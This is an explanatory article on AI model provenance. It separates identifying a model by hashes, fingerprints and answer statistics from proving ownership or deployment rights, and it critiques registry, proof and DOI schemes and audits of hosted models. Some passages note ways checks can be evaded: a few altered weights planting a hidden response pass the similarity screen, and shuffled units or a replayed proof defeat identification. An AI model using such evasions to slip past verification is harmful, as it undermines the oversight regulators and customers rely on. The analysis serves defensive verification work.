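# AI model provenance: separating which model it is from who owns it and who may deploy it

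## Which model it is, who owns it and who may run it

AI model provenance is the history of a trained model: who made it, what they built it from, how it has changed since and who has held it. A regulator may want to know whether the model running in a product is the one that passed a safety test. A company buying an AI start-up will want to know whether the start-up owns its model. A hospital's lawyer will want to know whether the hospital may use a model that is already on its servers. These questions are about identity, ownership and permission respectively, and good evidence on one can be irrelevant to the others.

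Researchers do not always separate which model it is from who owns it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents a way to recognise a language model from its answers alone and describes it as "ownership verification", although the method detects a pattern in the text a model writes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses "provenance" more narrowly, to mean identifying a model ("What model is this?") and tracing its changes since release, neither of which shows who owns it.

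### The technical tools

A neural network's **weights** are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan for combining them, the weights determine how the model responds to an input. The weights are stored in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy.

A **digest** is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which accepts data of almost any length. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, specifies several such functions, including SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the input will almost certainly change the digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. If a developer publishes the digest of a weights file and someone who downloads the file computes the same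 digest, the downloaded copy matches the developer's file bit for bit.

That strictness is a drawback once somebody alters the model, because cryptographic hashes "break after any weight modification" (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026). A **fingerprint** is a measurement of the weights or outputs that survives small changes to the model and gives a degree of match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes one from how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer. This fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MiB and still works after fine-tuning (further training), pruning (deleting some weights), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging with another model. A close match suggests a common origin, though *Training Leaves Traces* cautions that similarity does not by itself certify that one model inherited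 its weights from another.

Digests and fingerprints therefore suit different relationships between models. Cisco's list of provenance links includes byte-equivalent copies and models that descend from an earlier one through further training, mechanical conversion, or distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an old one. A digest is enough to identify an exact copy. For descendants, people need fingerprints and a stated rule for what still counts as the same model, because model identity is something people choose, as Glukhov (2026) argues in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*.

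A **digital signature** links a file to the holder of a private key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer typically hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A model usually consists of several files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends hashing each file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest.

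A public key is only a number, so a valid signature does not show whose key made it. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can, for example, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. Certificates address this problem by linking keys to names. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* describes the authority's signature as an assertion, and the certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checking.

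A **certificate chain** links several of these statements. Suppose a software company already trusts authority R. R certifies a smaller authority, which certifies firm A, whose key signed a model. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, by Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, sets the internet's standard for such certificates. *Certificate Chain and Certification Path Validation*, a guide to the checking procedure, lists the main conditions: the trusted authority issued the first certificate, the party named in each certificate issued the next, and every certificate was valid at the time in question.

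A **registry** is a record, kept by an identified body, that links an identifier to a person, a status or both. One example in use today is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for a single legal entity that anyone can look up to find the company behind it. A model registry could similarly list a model's digest beside its owner's name and a status of "approved" or "withdrawn".

An **attestation** is a signed report, often from a hardware chip, of what software or model a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general design in which a machine sends evidence about itself to a verifier, which appraises the evidence and passes the result to whoever has a decision to make. In one of its examples, a manufacturer wants to stop customers from inspecting the machine-learning model inside its devices, so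 its server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after a device passes attestation.

### Why the weights cannot show who owns them

W stands for a model's weights. A digest is a function of W alone; *AI Identification* (2026), a proposal for giving models identity numbers, writes it as SHA-256(W). A fingerprint taken from the weights is also a function of W. A fingerprint taken from the model's answers also depends on the tester's questions and on any randomness in how the model picks its words. But with the same questions and settings, the answers follow the same statistical pattern whoever owns the model. f(W) can therefore stand for any of these identifiers.

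Now describe a situation by its weights, its owner and its permissions. Take two situations:

- (W, O₁, P₁)
- (W, O₂, P₂)

If two situations involve the same weights W but different owners, O₁ and O₂, and different permissions, P₁ and P₂, the identifier is f(W) in both. Any rule g that infers the owner from the identifier therefore gives the same answer, g(f(W)), in both situations, and must be wrong in at least one. The same argument applies to a rule that infers the permissions.

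The argument still holds if f(W) is the complete list of weights at full precision. A longer hash or a better fingerprint can make it possible to identify W more exactly, or to recognise it when it has been more heavily disguised, but this doesn't help establish who owns it.

Two natural ways to tie a model's weights to its owner both rely on someone's statement about who the owner is. Developers can embed a mark or a secret in the weights that points to them, but it will still point to them after they sell the model. If the new owner replaces the mark, the weights change, and every older copy still carries the old one. Alternatively, someone can hash the owner's name together with the weights. The hash depends on the name, but a person has to supply the name, and the hash function works the same way if it is false.

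A digest is still very useful for looking up who owns a model. If a reliable record states that firm B owned the model with digest *d* on 1 March, anyone holding a file with digest *d* can find the record and learn who owned that model on that date. The digest shows only which model it is, so the ownership information has to come from the record. Kech (2026) similarly argues in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that identifiers for the models underlying AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, "do not address who is accountable". Kech runs the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier and so has a product to recommend, but the logic on this point is sound.

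### A model sold, licensed and stolen

In a hypothetical case, firm A trains a model and sells it to firm B, along with every right A has in it. B licenses it to a hospital until 30 June. In May a thief copies the model file from the hospital's server. The contracts are valid, and nobody alters the weights.

| Date (2026) | Event | Digest | Owner | Who may run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A finishes training and signs the file | 9f2c…41 | A | A |
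| 1 March | A sells the model to B | 9f2c…41 | B | B |
| 1 April | B's licence to the hospital begins | 9f2c…41 | B | B and the hospital |
| 15 May | A thief copies the file | 9f2c…41 | B | B and the hospital |
| 1 July | The licence has run out | 9f2c…41 | B | B |

On 15 May four parties may well hold the file, if A kept a backup. Each can compute the correct digest and give proof of possession, which is evidence that it holds the weights, whether or not it has a right to them. *AI Identification* proposes a cryptographic version of this proof that would let a party show it holds the registered weights without revealing them. The proposal also assumes that outsiders may copy weights without authorisation, and a thief with a complete copy has the weights needed for such a proof.

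A's signature from January depends on A's private key as well as on W, so the f(W) argument doesn't apply to it. It is good evidence that A once had this file and vouched for it. But the signature still verifies on 1 July, four months after A sold the model. B and the thief can also sign the file with their own keys, and their signatures will verify too. The Coalition for Secure AI lists among the benefits of signing that producers can "assert ownership over their models", but under its approach the buyer has to decide whether to trust the party making the assertion. Establishing that B is the owner requires the contract of 1 March.

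In the last row, the hospital's permission ends at midnight on 30 June, but the model file on its disk is unchanged and gives the same answers. The model will keep running unless someone has set up the server to enforce the licence terms.

The digest can also change while ownership of the original model and permission to run it stay the same. Suppose the licence allows the hospital to fine-tune the model on its own records, and it does so on 20 April. The new version has a new digest, but B still owns the original and the hospital may still run the model. The contract determines who owns the fine-tuned version, which nobody could work out by comparing the two digests.

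### The comparison with a car

The same separation exists for cars. A chassis number (called a vehicle identification number in the US) identifies the car. According to the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, a title proves ownership, while a registration shows that the car can be legally driven. A sale requires updating the title, and a change of address requires updating the registration. In some states, the owner must also renew the registration every year.

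The title connects the number to a person. *What's the difference between a car title and car registration?*, from the insurer Progressive, explains that the title carries the identification number and the owner's name and address, and that the buyer, the seller and a state official sign it. The stamped metal does not show who owns the car. Official rules also affect the distinction between title and registration. For example, when someone brings in a car from a state that does not issue a title for it, Connecticut's Department of Motor Vehicles asks for the previous owner's registration instead.

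The comparison fails in an important way, because a car can be in only one place. When it is stolen, the owner no longer has it and notices. The thief in the example above left the hospital's copy and B's copy unchanged. Two cars with the same chassis number are a sign of fraud, but a thousand servers holding files with the same digest may be a lawful deployment. Because a digest identifies a file's content rather than a particular copy, it cannot distinguish the licensed copy from the stolen one. Permission to run a model therefore has to name a party, and often a place or a period, since naming the model doesn't specify which copies the permission covers.

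A car keeps the chassis number its manufacturer assigned, even after a new engine and a coat of paint. A digest is computed from a file's contents, so nobody can remove it, but anyone can get a different one by changing a single bit of the file.

### When the papers are in order

The weights can also change while the owner and the permissions stay the same. On 1 May the hospital has a valid licence from the rightful owner, but one of its engineers loads a compressed version of the model to save memory, or loads last year's model by mistake. The contract of sale and the licence are unchanged. A patient's lawyer who examined both documents would find them in order and learn nothing about which weights produced a given answer.

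Coslett (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* that deployed systems authenticate files, credentials and software agents but do not verify which network is doing the computing. Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI, has patent applications pending and stands to gain from concern about this gap, but the gap does follow logically. *AID-1* (2026), a draft circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns that model names, deployment IDs, API credentials (the keys that let a program call a service) and embedded public keys do not by themselves establish trusted identity, delegated authority or provenance.

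Someone has to link the papers to the machine. The hospital's licence could state the digest of the model it covers. A chip in the server could then attest that the weights in memory have that digest, and a checker could compare the date with 30 June. Together, these would give the checker grounds to conclude that this hospital may run this model today. The attestation alone would not be enough. In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, the party that receives an attestation result applies its own policy before it authorises anything, and that policy has to come from someone with the right to set it.

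For any certificate, register entry or match score, it helps to ask what it establishes, who vouches for it and what happens when the facts change. A published digest establishes that two files are identical, provided the publisher's reference value is correct. After any edit to the weights, the digest no longer matches until someone records a new one. The hospital's licence establishes that a named party has permission until a fixed date. That permission relies on B's word and can't exceed the rights B itself holds. If B cancels the licence early, the server will stop only if someone at the hospital acts on the notice or the software checks for one.

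## A proposed AI identity number built from a hash of the weights

*AI Identification*, published in *Sustainability* in February 2026, proposes giving every stable version of an AI model an official number. The number comes from a hash of the weights, and a registry entry adds an owner, a date and a test result. A single entry would then bear on the model's identity, its ownership and, to some extent, permission to deploy it, so it matters which parts of the entry relate to which of these.

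### Two hashes and a readable code

The developer first computes the digest of the weights, W:

H = SHA-256(W)

It then joins a code for the company to the front of H and hashes the result:

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code ∥ H)

The symbol ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Programmers call this kind of prefix a namespace because it gives each company its own set of numbers.

The second hash gives one model a different number at each company that registers it. The paper says this step is meant to prevent two issuers from ending up with the same number. But the chance that two different models share a SHA-256 digest is already negligible, as the paper points out, and hashing again to the same length can't reduce it.

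Both formulas depend on everyone turning W into bytes in the same way. Common software formats such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX lay out the same numbers differently on disk, so one model saved in two formats has two digests. The plan therefore requires each publisher to commit to a deterministic export routine. If firms A and B choose different routines, a model that A sells to B will get a new H even though its weights have not changed.

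A 64-character digest is hard to read aloud, so the plan adds a second identifier. The paper's example for OpenAI's GPT-4o is US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. Its parts are, from left to right, a country, an owner, a model family, a version, a date, a short "tail" derived from the end of H, and a checksum for catching typing errors.

### Registration and the ledger

Registration has five steps:

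1. The registration authority sets up a smart contract, a small program on the ledger that accepts entries.
2. The developer prepares a signed bundle of metadata with both identifiers. It does not share the weights with the authority.
3. The authority verifies the submitted information, signs a credential and sets the model's testing status to "U", for Undecided.
4. The ledger records the identifiers, the developer's signature, the status and the reference data for later proofs.
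5. The developer embeds the credential in every running copy of the model.

After testing, the status becomes "P" (Pass) or "F" (Fail), and a model needs a "P" before anyone may deploy it in a regulated field. A retired model has the status "X".

The ledger is a blockchain, which here means a record that parties can add to but whose past entries nobody can rewrite undetected. The paper would also accept a ledger run by a closed group of members, or any other append-only store with the same guarantees. It objects to an ordinary spreadsheet because whoever keeps it could alter last year's entries. An append-only record does prevent that, and a regulator could not later deny having passed a model. But false entries also become permanent. If the authority wrongly believes an applicant, it can only add a later entry that contradicts the first.

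The parts of an entry answer different questions:

| Part of the entry | What it records | Question it bears on | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest H | The exact weights | Identity | Anyone who has W |
| AI-ID | H joined to a company code | Identity, plus a claim about the issuer | Anyone for the arithmetic, the authority for the claim |
| Country | The developer's origin or main jurisdiction | Background to ownership | The authority |
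| Owner ID | The organisation that developed the model | Ownership, in name | The authority |
| Family and version | Labels chosen by the owner | Identity, loosely | The owner |
| Date | Day of registration or issue | When someone made the claim | The authority |
| Hash tail | Four characters derived from H | Identity, weakly | Anyone who has H |
| Checksum | Typing errors | None of them | Anyone |
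| Developer's signature | Which key signed the bundle | Who made the claim | Whoever certified the key |
| Status | U, P, F or X | Permission, in part | The authority |

The plan defines the "owner" field as a code for the developing organisation, which owns the model only until it is first sold. In the earlier example, firm A was still the developer after it sold its model to firm B. None of the plan's five steps covers a sale. B would presumably register the same weights again under its own code, and somebody would have to mark A's entry "Retired" even though the model was still in use.

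The status describes a model and doesn't name anyone who may run it. The hospital can see from a "P" that the model passed, but the entry has no place to record that the hospital's licence ends on 30 June. The five steps also don't require the testers to confirm that the model in front of them is the one on the ledger. The authority can't check this by recomputing H, because it never receives W. The testers would have to hash the file themselves or obtain some proof that it matches.

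The hash tail is four letters or digits, which allows at most about 1.7 million combinations. Someone who wants a particular tail can keep changing insignificant bits in the file until the hash ends that way. The paper describes the readable code as not cryptographically secure, so this is harmless as long as nobody treats the code as proof.

### Three valid numbers for one model

Suppose A, B and the thief who copied the hospital's file each apply the two formulas. The values below are invented, but they follow the pattern the formulas would produce.

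| Who computes it | Company code | Digest H | AI-ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, which trained the model | A01 | 9f2c…41 | 51d0…7a |
| Firm B, which bought it | B01 | 9f2c…41 | c83e…09 |
| The thief | T01 | 9f2c…41 | 2ab6…f4 |

A checker who has W and the code T01 will get 2ab6…f4, the number the thief claimed, because the formula accepts any company code.

The thief did not need the weights to compute an AI-ID. The second formula uses H, not W, so anyone who knows H can compute an AI-ID for a model they have never held. It is unclear whether outsiders would know H. *AI Identification* describes the AI-ID as the only identifier disclosed to external systems, but later lists H among the contents of each ledger entry. If H is kept private, no outsider can tell that the three AI-IDs above belong to one model. Publishing H would let strangers compute AI-IDs, but it would also let everyone see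 that three companies have registered the same weights. Publishing seems the better choice, because a duplicate H is the best clue to theft that the scheme produces.

A duplicate digest is only a clue to theft. B's application in March and the thief's in May would look alike to the authority, because each pairs a digest already on the ledger with a new company code. A rule against duplicates would shut out B, the honest buyer. A rule that the first registrant owns the model would reward anyone who stole it and registered it before the developer did. A thief could also avoid creating a duplicate by changing one bit of the weights, which would produce a new digest.

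The contract of 1 March distinguishes B from the thief, so the authority has to ask for it, read it and decide whether it is genuine. That check links the number to an owner. The plan has the authority verify "submitted information" but doesn't specify what evidence of ownership an applicant must submit.

### What the zero-knowledge proof proves

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the general method. The prover writes a computation as a large set of equations, then convinces the checker that it knows hidden values, called the witness, that satisfy all of them. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds, while producing the proof can take far longer than the computation itself.

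In the AI-ID plan, a cloud platform or other gatekeeper would challenge a model at certain checkpoints, and the system running it would reply with a proof that it holds the registered weights. The natural statement to prove is:

*I know a W such that SHA-256(W) = H and SHA-256(company code ∥ H) = AI-ID.*

The paper contradicts itself here. It states that the proof does not recompute SHA-256(W), because this is infeasible for large models, but then lists these two equations as what the proof verifies, with W as the witness. Verifying the first equation with W hidden requires computing SHA-256 on the whole of W inside the proof.

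The worry about how much computation the proof needs is justified. A model with a billion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, or about 31 million blocks of 64 bytes. SHA-256 puts every block through 64 rounds, or 2 billion rounds in all. At the paper's assumed speed of 10,000 to 50,000 equations a second, the proof would take between 11 hours and a little over two days even if each round needed only one equation, and each needs many more.

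*Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) timed proofs that a small model had produced a given output, with and without recomputing a SHA-256 hash of the weights inside the proof. For a digit recogniser with 8,000 weights, the hash raised the time from 2.9 seconds to about 77 seconds. For an image model with 280,000 weights, the time rose from 55 seconds to about 19 minutes. Proving ran out of memory for every model tested with 3.5 million weights or more.

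Now take out the expensive part, as the paper also proposes. The statement that remains is:

*I know an H such that SHA-256(company code ∥ H) = AI-ID.*

H is 32 bytes long. If it is on the ledger, anyone can make this proof, and even if it is secret, so can anyone who has received it in an email. The proof takes little compute, but it is no longer evidence that the prover has the weights.

Here is who would pass each version of the proof for A's registered number:

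| Prover | Proof that hashes W | Proof that starts from H |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B, the owner | Passes | Passes |
| The hospital after its licence has ended | Passes | Passes |
| The thief with an unaltered copy | Passes | Passes |
| A stranger who knows only H | Fails | Passes |
| The hospital, if it kept only its fine-tuned version | Fails | Passes |

The f(W) argument implies that the thief passes whenever B does, because both hold the same W. The paper claims that people who deploy stolen or slightly modified weights without registering them cannot evade the controls, since any alteration breaks the match with H. This is true of modified copies, but an unmodified stolen copy still matches H. The check also rejects the hospital that fine-tuned the model under a valid licence, because its weights no longer match H.

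A smaller flaw is that someone could record a valid proof and send it again later, because its public inputs, the AI-ID and the company code, are the same at every checkpoint. The usual fix is to include the gatekeeper's fresh random number in the statement being proved. Even then, someone without the weights could forward the challenge to someone who has them.

Faster proofs are now available, though they don't use the paper's formula. *AI Identification* puts the practical limit for proofs about neural networks at 10 to 50 million weights. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one pass through a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, FlashProve handles the 400.7-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick and keeps the weights hidden.

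Large-model provers rely on commitments designed for the purpose. A commitment is a short value that fixes the weights in advance, and the prover can later show that the weights in a proof agree with it. Lycklama and colleagues do this by treating the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial:

w(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …

The weights are encoded as a polynomial w. The checker picks a random number β, and the prover shows that w(β) is the same for the weights in the proof and the weights in the commitment. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and β has roughly 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so a substitute for a model with 81 million weights would pass the check less than once in 2²²⁰ attempts. For a GPT-2 language model of that size, the check added 8% or 14% to the proving time, depending on the proof system.

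A registry could adopt this by recording such a commitment beside the SHA-256 digest, but repeated proofs against one commitment can gradually leak the weights. *Sable* estimates that, without zero-knowledge protection, a design like its own would expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. Lycklama and colleagues note that FlashProve avoids this leakage by periodically refreshing its commitment. An identity number tied to that commitment would go out of date even though the weights had not changed, and a trusted party would have to link each new value to the old one. The thief can also make the faster proof, so none of this helps against theft.

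*AI Identification* reports no experiments. It leaves for later work how long proofs take to generate, how much computation it takes to hash large models, and how its proposed similarity score for updated models behaves. It also assumes that developers and regulators cooperate in good faith, and suggests that regulators may need site visits where they don't. The controls work only in places that require a proof before letting a model run, such as cloud platforms and app stores, and the plan does not address a thief who runs the model on private machines.

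### When the weights change

The hospital's fine-tuning on 20 April changed the digest. Under the plan, a significant modification to the weights requires a new AI-ID. But the paper accepts that registering every small update would be a burden, and compares a model to someone with a driving licence, whose old photo will do until their face has changed too much.

It proposes measuring the difference with the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance (LZJD). Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, tested LZJD as a tool for finding similar files in forensic investigations, after its use on malware. The method cuts each file into pieces and compares the two sets of pieces. It reads from the start of a file, takes the shortest piece it has not already collected, and repeats from the end of that piece.

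Take a file containing only AABABB. The first piece is A. The next letter is another A, which is already in the set, so the piece grows to AB. After that, A and AB are both in the set, so the piece grows to ABB. The set is {A, AB, ABB}. Now change the first letter, giving BABABB. The set becomes {B, A, BA, BB}. The distance is one minus the share of pieces that the two sets have in common:

distance = 1 − (pieces in both sets ÷ pieces in either set) = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83

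A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. A six-letter example exaggerates the effect of one change, but Raff and Nicholas acknowledge that similar files can produce different sets. In their tests, this affected the scores but did not seem to harm the method's ability to match related files. Different files can also produce the same set. For example, AB and BA both produce {A, B}, so their distance is 0. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a general limitation of the measure.

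For speed, the practical version keeps only 1,024 hashed pieces from each file, which introduces an error of about 0.03. A regulator that set the threshold at 0.10 could not reliably separate a model at 0.09 from one at 0.11.

The paper leaves the threshold to regulators or an organisation's own governing body, who may set it differently for different sectors. A model keeps its registration if it stays below the threshold; otherwise, the developer may face re-registration, a further review or limits on deployment. The paper suggests no values for the threshold, and would have had little basis for them without experiments on real models.

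LZJD compares files, and a file can change a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changes. According to the paper, the score is sensitive to file format, numerical precision, pruning and compression. If the hospital saved the model at lower precision, the score might well exceed the threshold. If an attacker altered a few weights to plant a hidden response, very few bytes would change and the score would probably stay below the threshold. The paper describes the score as a screening signal, not a measure of safety, but the screen could easily stop harmless changes and pass harmful ones.

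The threshold also conflicts with the hash. Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model has a distance of 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10. The hospital needn't register it again, but the new weights no longer hash to H, so the model fails the full proof at the next checkpoint. The paper mentions building drift thresholds into the proof. The prover would then have to show that its current weights are close to another, hidden set of weights that does hash to H. This requires running LZJD inside the proof in addition to the SHA-256 computation, which the paper has already ruled out because it takes too much computing power.

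The authority has never had the weights, so the developer has to make the comparison, and the developer has an interest in a low score. The paper suggests that regulators should require signed or cryptographic evidence that the developer compared the right files.

### Stating the rule of sameness

Glukhov, whose position paper appeared at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, raises a more basic difficulty. Different weights can give exactly the same function. Here is a tiny network with two hidden units:

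f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, −x)

Its weights, listed in order, are (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the two units changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3), but f(x) stays the same for every x because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. (On a real computer, tiny rounding differences can appear.) The two lists have unrelated digests. The number of possible orders for a layer with 4,096 hidden units has about 13,000 digits, and every further layer multiplies the total. Some parts of modern networks also allow continuous changes that preserve the output, such as rotating the internal space in which a model represents words and making matching changes elsewhere.

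*AI Identification* justifies hashing the weights by arguing that different weights generally mean different behaviour. Glukhov's examples show that this fails whenever somebody deliberately rearranges a network. A thief could shuffle the hidden units without making the model worse, then apply for a new number.

Testing behaviour instead can show that two models are different functions, but it cannot prove that they are the same one. They differ if they give different answers to the same question under fixed settings. Two models that agree on 10,000 questions may still disagree on the next one. Glukhov is especially concerned about a model altered to pass every test and then misbehave on one particular input.

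Glukhov proposes defining what counts as the same before claiming that two models are the same. For claims based on weights, the definition includes what physicists call a gauge fix, a convention for choosing among equivalent descriptions. In the small network above, the convention could list the hidden units in order of their incoming weight. Both versions would then become (−1, 2, 5, 3) and have the same digest. Such a rule removes only the differences it was written for, so sorting would not remove differences caused by rotations, for example.

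The digest part of the AI-ID plan largely meets this requirement. It treats two models as the same if a fixed export routine turns them into identical bytes. This rule is clear but strict, and how much the strictness matters depends on the purpose. A regulator checking that a hospital runs the approved model will get some false alarms, which a phone call or a new registration can resolve, but an investigator looking for stolen copies will miss every copy that someone has rearranged.

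The threshold half has a more serious problem. Glukhov asks for an equivalence relation, which requires, among other things, that if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. A threshold doesn't guarantee this. With a limit of 0.10, a March version could be 0.08 away from both the January and May versions while those two are 0.15 apart. The plan measures every update against the registered original, which sensibly stops a model from drifting away in small steps. But if the developer registers both the January and May versions, the March version is within the limit for both, and the plan has no rule for which AI-ID it should carry.

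### The proposal to use DOIs

*Algorithmic Identity Based on Metaparameters* (Braga, Braga and colleagues, 2026) starts with the institution and proposes giving algorithms DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to academic articles. For a trained model, the DOI would cover the file of weights and its model card, a document describing the model's uses and limits. The DOI's record would include a field called "Responsible_Institution" for the legally responsible entity, and another for a public key.

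Someone who wants to check a model looks up the model's public key and sends the server a random number. The server signs it with the matching private key, and the checker verifies the signature. The thief from the hospital, who has the weights but not the private key, would fail this check but pass the AI-ID proof. However, the signature doesn't depend on the weights, so a server with the right key can sign the random number whatever model it is running. The proposed record has fields for the code repository and the training data but none for a digest of the weights.

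Braga and colleagues claim that only the entity with legal custody of the algorithm could operate under its DOI, but the protocol shows only that someone controls the key. If firm A sold its model, it could go on signing until someone replaced the key in the record. The responsible institution is also not necessarily the model's owner or the party with permission to run it. For example, a hospital may be legally responsible for how it uses a model that it has only licensed.

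The DOI proposal's rule for changes is looser than the AI-ID rule. Small fixes get a version suffix, while complete retraining or a change to the core logic requires a new DOI with a link to the old one. The proposal doesn't specify which of these applies to fine-tuning, which falls somewhere between the two. It also has no procedure for checking the name in the "Responsible_Institution" field, so the name is only as reliable as the agency that accepts it.

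## Checking which model an online service is running

Suppose the hospital stops running the model on its own server and instead pays a hosting company for access. The hospital's software sends questions to the company's API, the interface other programs use to reach the service, and gets text back. The hospital never receives the weights, so it has nothing to hash. The company could keep the right file on disk, truthfully publish its digest, 9f2c…41, and still answer every question with a cheaper model.

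Hashing the model file on the company's server wouldn't show which model is running either. Fall Risk AI's *Trustfall Lite*, a tool that hashes model files and looks up the digests in a signed registry, comes with a notice that it doesn't verify which model is running or the model's legal provenance. Hardware attestation could connect the file to the running program, but the company would have to set it up. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers acting alone can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. Without the company's help, customers have to use the service's answers to judge which model is running.

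### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model picks its words at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. If you ask two models for a random colour many times, one may favour blue and the other red. A statistical check uses these habits:

1. Put some short questions, many times each, to a deployment you trust, such as the developer's own service. Record how often each answer comes up.
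2. Put the same questions to the suspect service.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of frequencies.
4. Accept the service's claim if the distance is below a threshold.

A common choice for step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For one question, let P(a) be answer a's share of the trusted answers, Q(a) its share of the suspect service's answers, and M(a) the average of the two. Then:

distance = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

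Each sum runs over all the answers, and an answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. (Some writers reserve the word "distance" for the square root of this number.)

Here are invented results for "Name a random colour", with 20 answers from each source:

| | Trusted reference | Service 1 | Service 2 |
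|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Distance from the reference | – | 0.009 | 0.344 |

For Service 2, the shares of blue, green and red are (0.75, 0.25, 0) in the reference and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) in the service, so M is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The first sum is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.439. The second is 0.25 × log₂(0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(2) = 0.25. Adding half of each gives 0.344. With a threshold of 0.2, Service 1 passes and Service 2 fails.

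A tester who lowers the threshold catches more substitutes but also rejects more honest services, because their answers vary by chance. Asking more questions and averaging the distances reduces both errors.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) tested how little text such a check needs. An earlier method, Model Equality Testing (2024), compared whole passages and found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that did not match those from Meta's own weights for the Llama models they sold. Bruckner asked only for one-word answers to ten tasks, such as picking a random number, naming a favourite colour or flipping a coin, each in four languages. For less than $35, the study collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies.

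The models were bad at giving random answers. Asked 30 times in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves with each other and with halves from other models. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, the check rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 questions, both error rates were 10.6%.

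An error rate of 7.3% is too high to support an accusation. If 5 services out of 100 run substitute models, the check would catch four or five of them but also flag about seven of the other 95, so most flagged services would be running the model they advertise. The check is still a good first screen because a re-test costs a few cents at most.

The fingerprint also shifts when a different company serves the same model. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. When the reference came from another provider, the chance that a genuine match scored closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers, and in 10 of them the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. One of the larger gaps, 0.392, was between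 GPT-4 served by OpenAI and by Microsoft's Azure, a documented sales channel. Bruckner therefore reports these gaps as statistical deviations, not as fraud, and lists updated weights, approved quantization and caching among the innocent explanations.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks which of 94 known models is most likely to have given a set of answers. The questions are of the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models might say "lavender", but a model that once said "petrichor" tends to say it again. For each candidate, Parikh estimates the probability of every answer from that model's past answers and adds up the logarithms:

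score = Σ log(estimated probability of the answer)

The method selects the candidate model with the highest score. Adding a small constant to every count keeps one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Using one answer to each of 40 questions, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. On a slightly smaller set of questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance identified the right model only 65% of the time, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution.

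In October, Parikh applied this to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, an endpoint being one company's offer of one model. They covered 13 models with openly released weights, and 92 of the 96 matched the model they claimed to be. Parikh then investigated the other four:

| Claimed model | Closest match in the audit | Result of the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | A different company's model |
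| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably the claimed model with its reasoning mode off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

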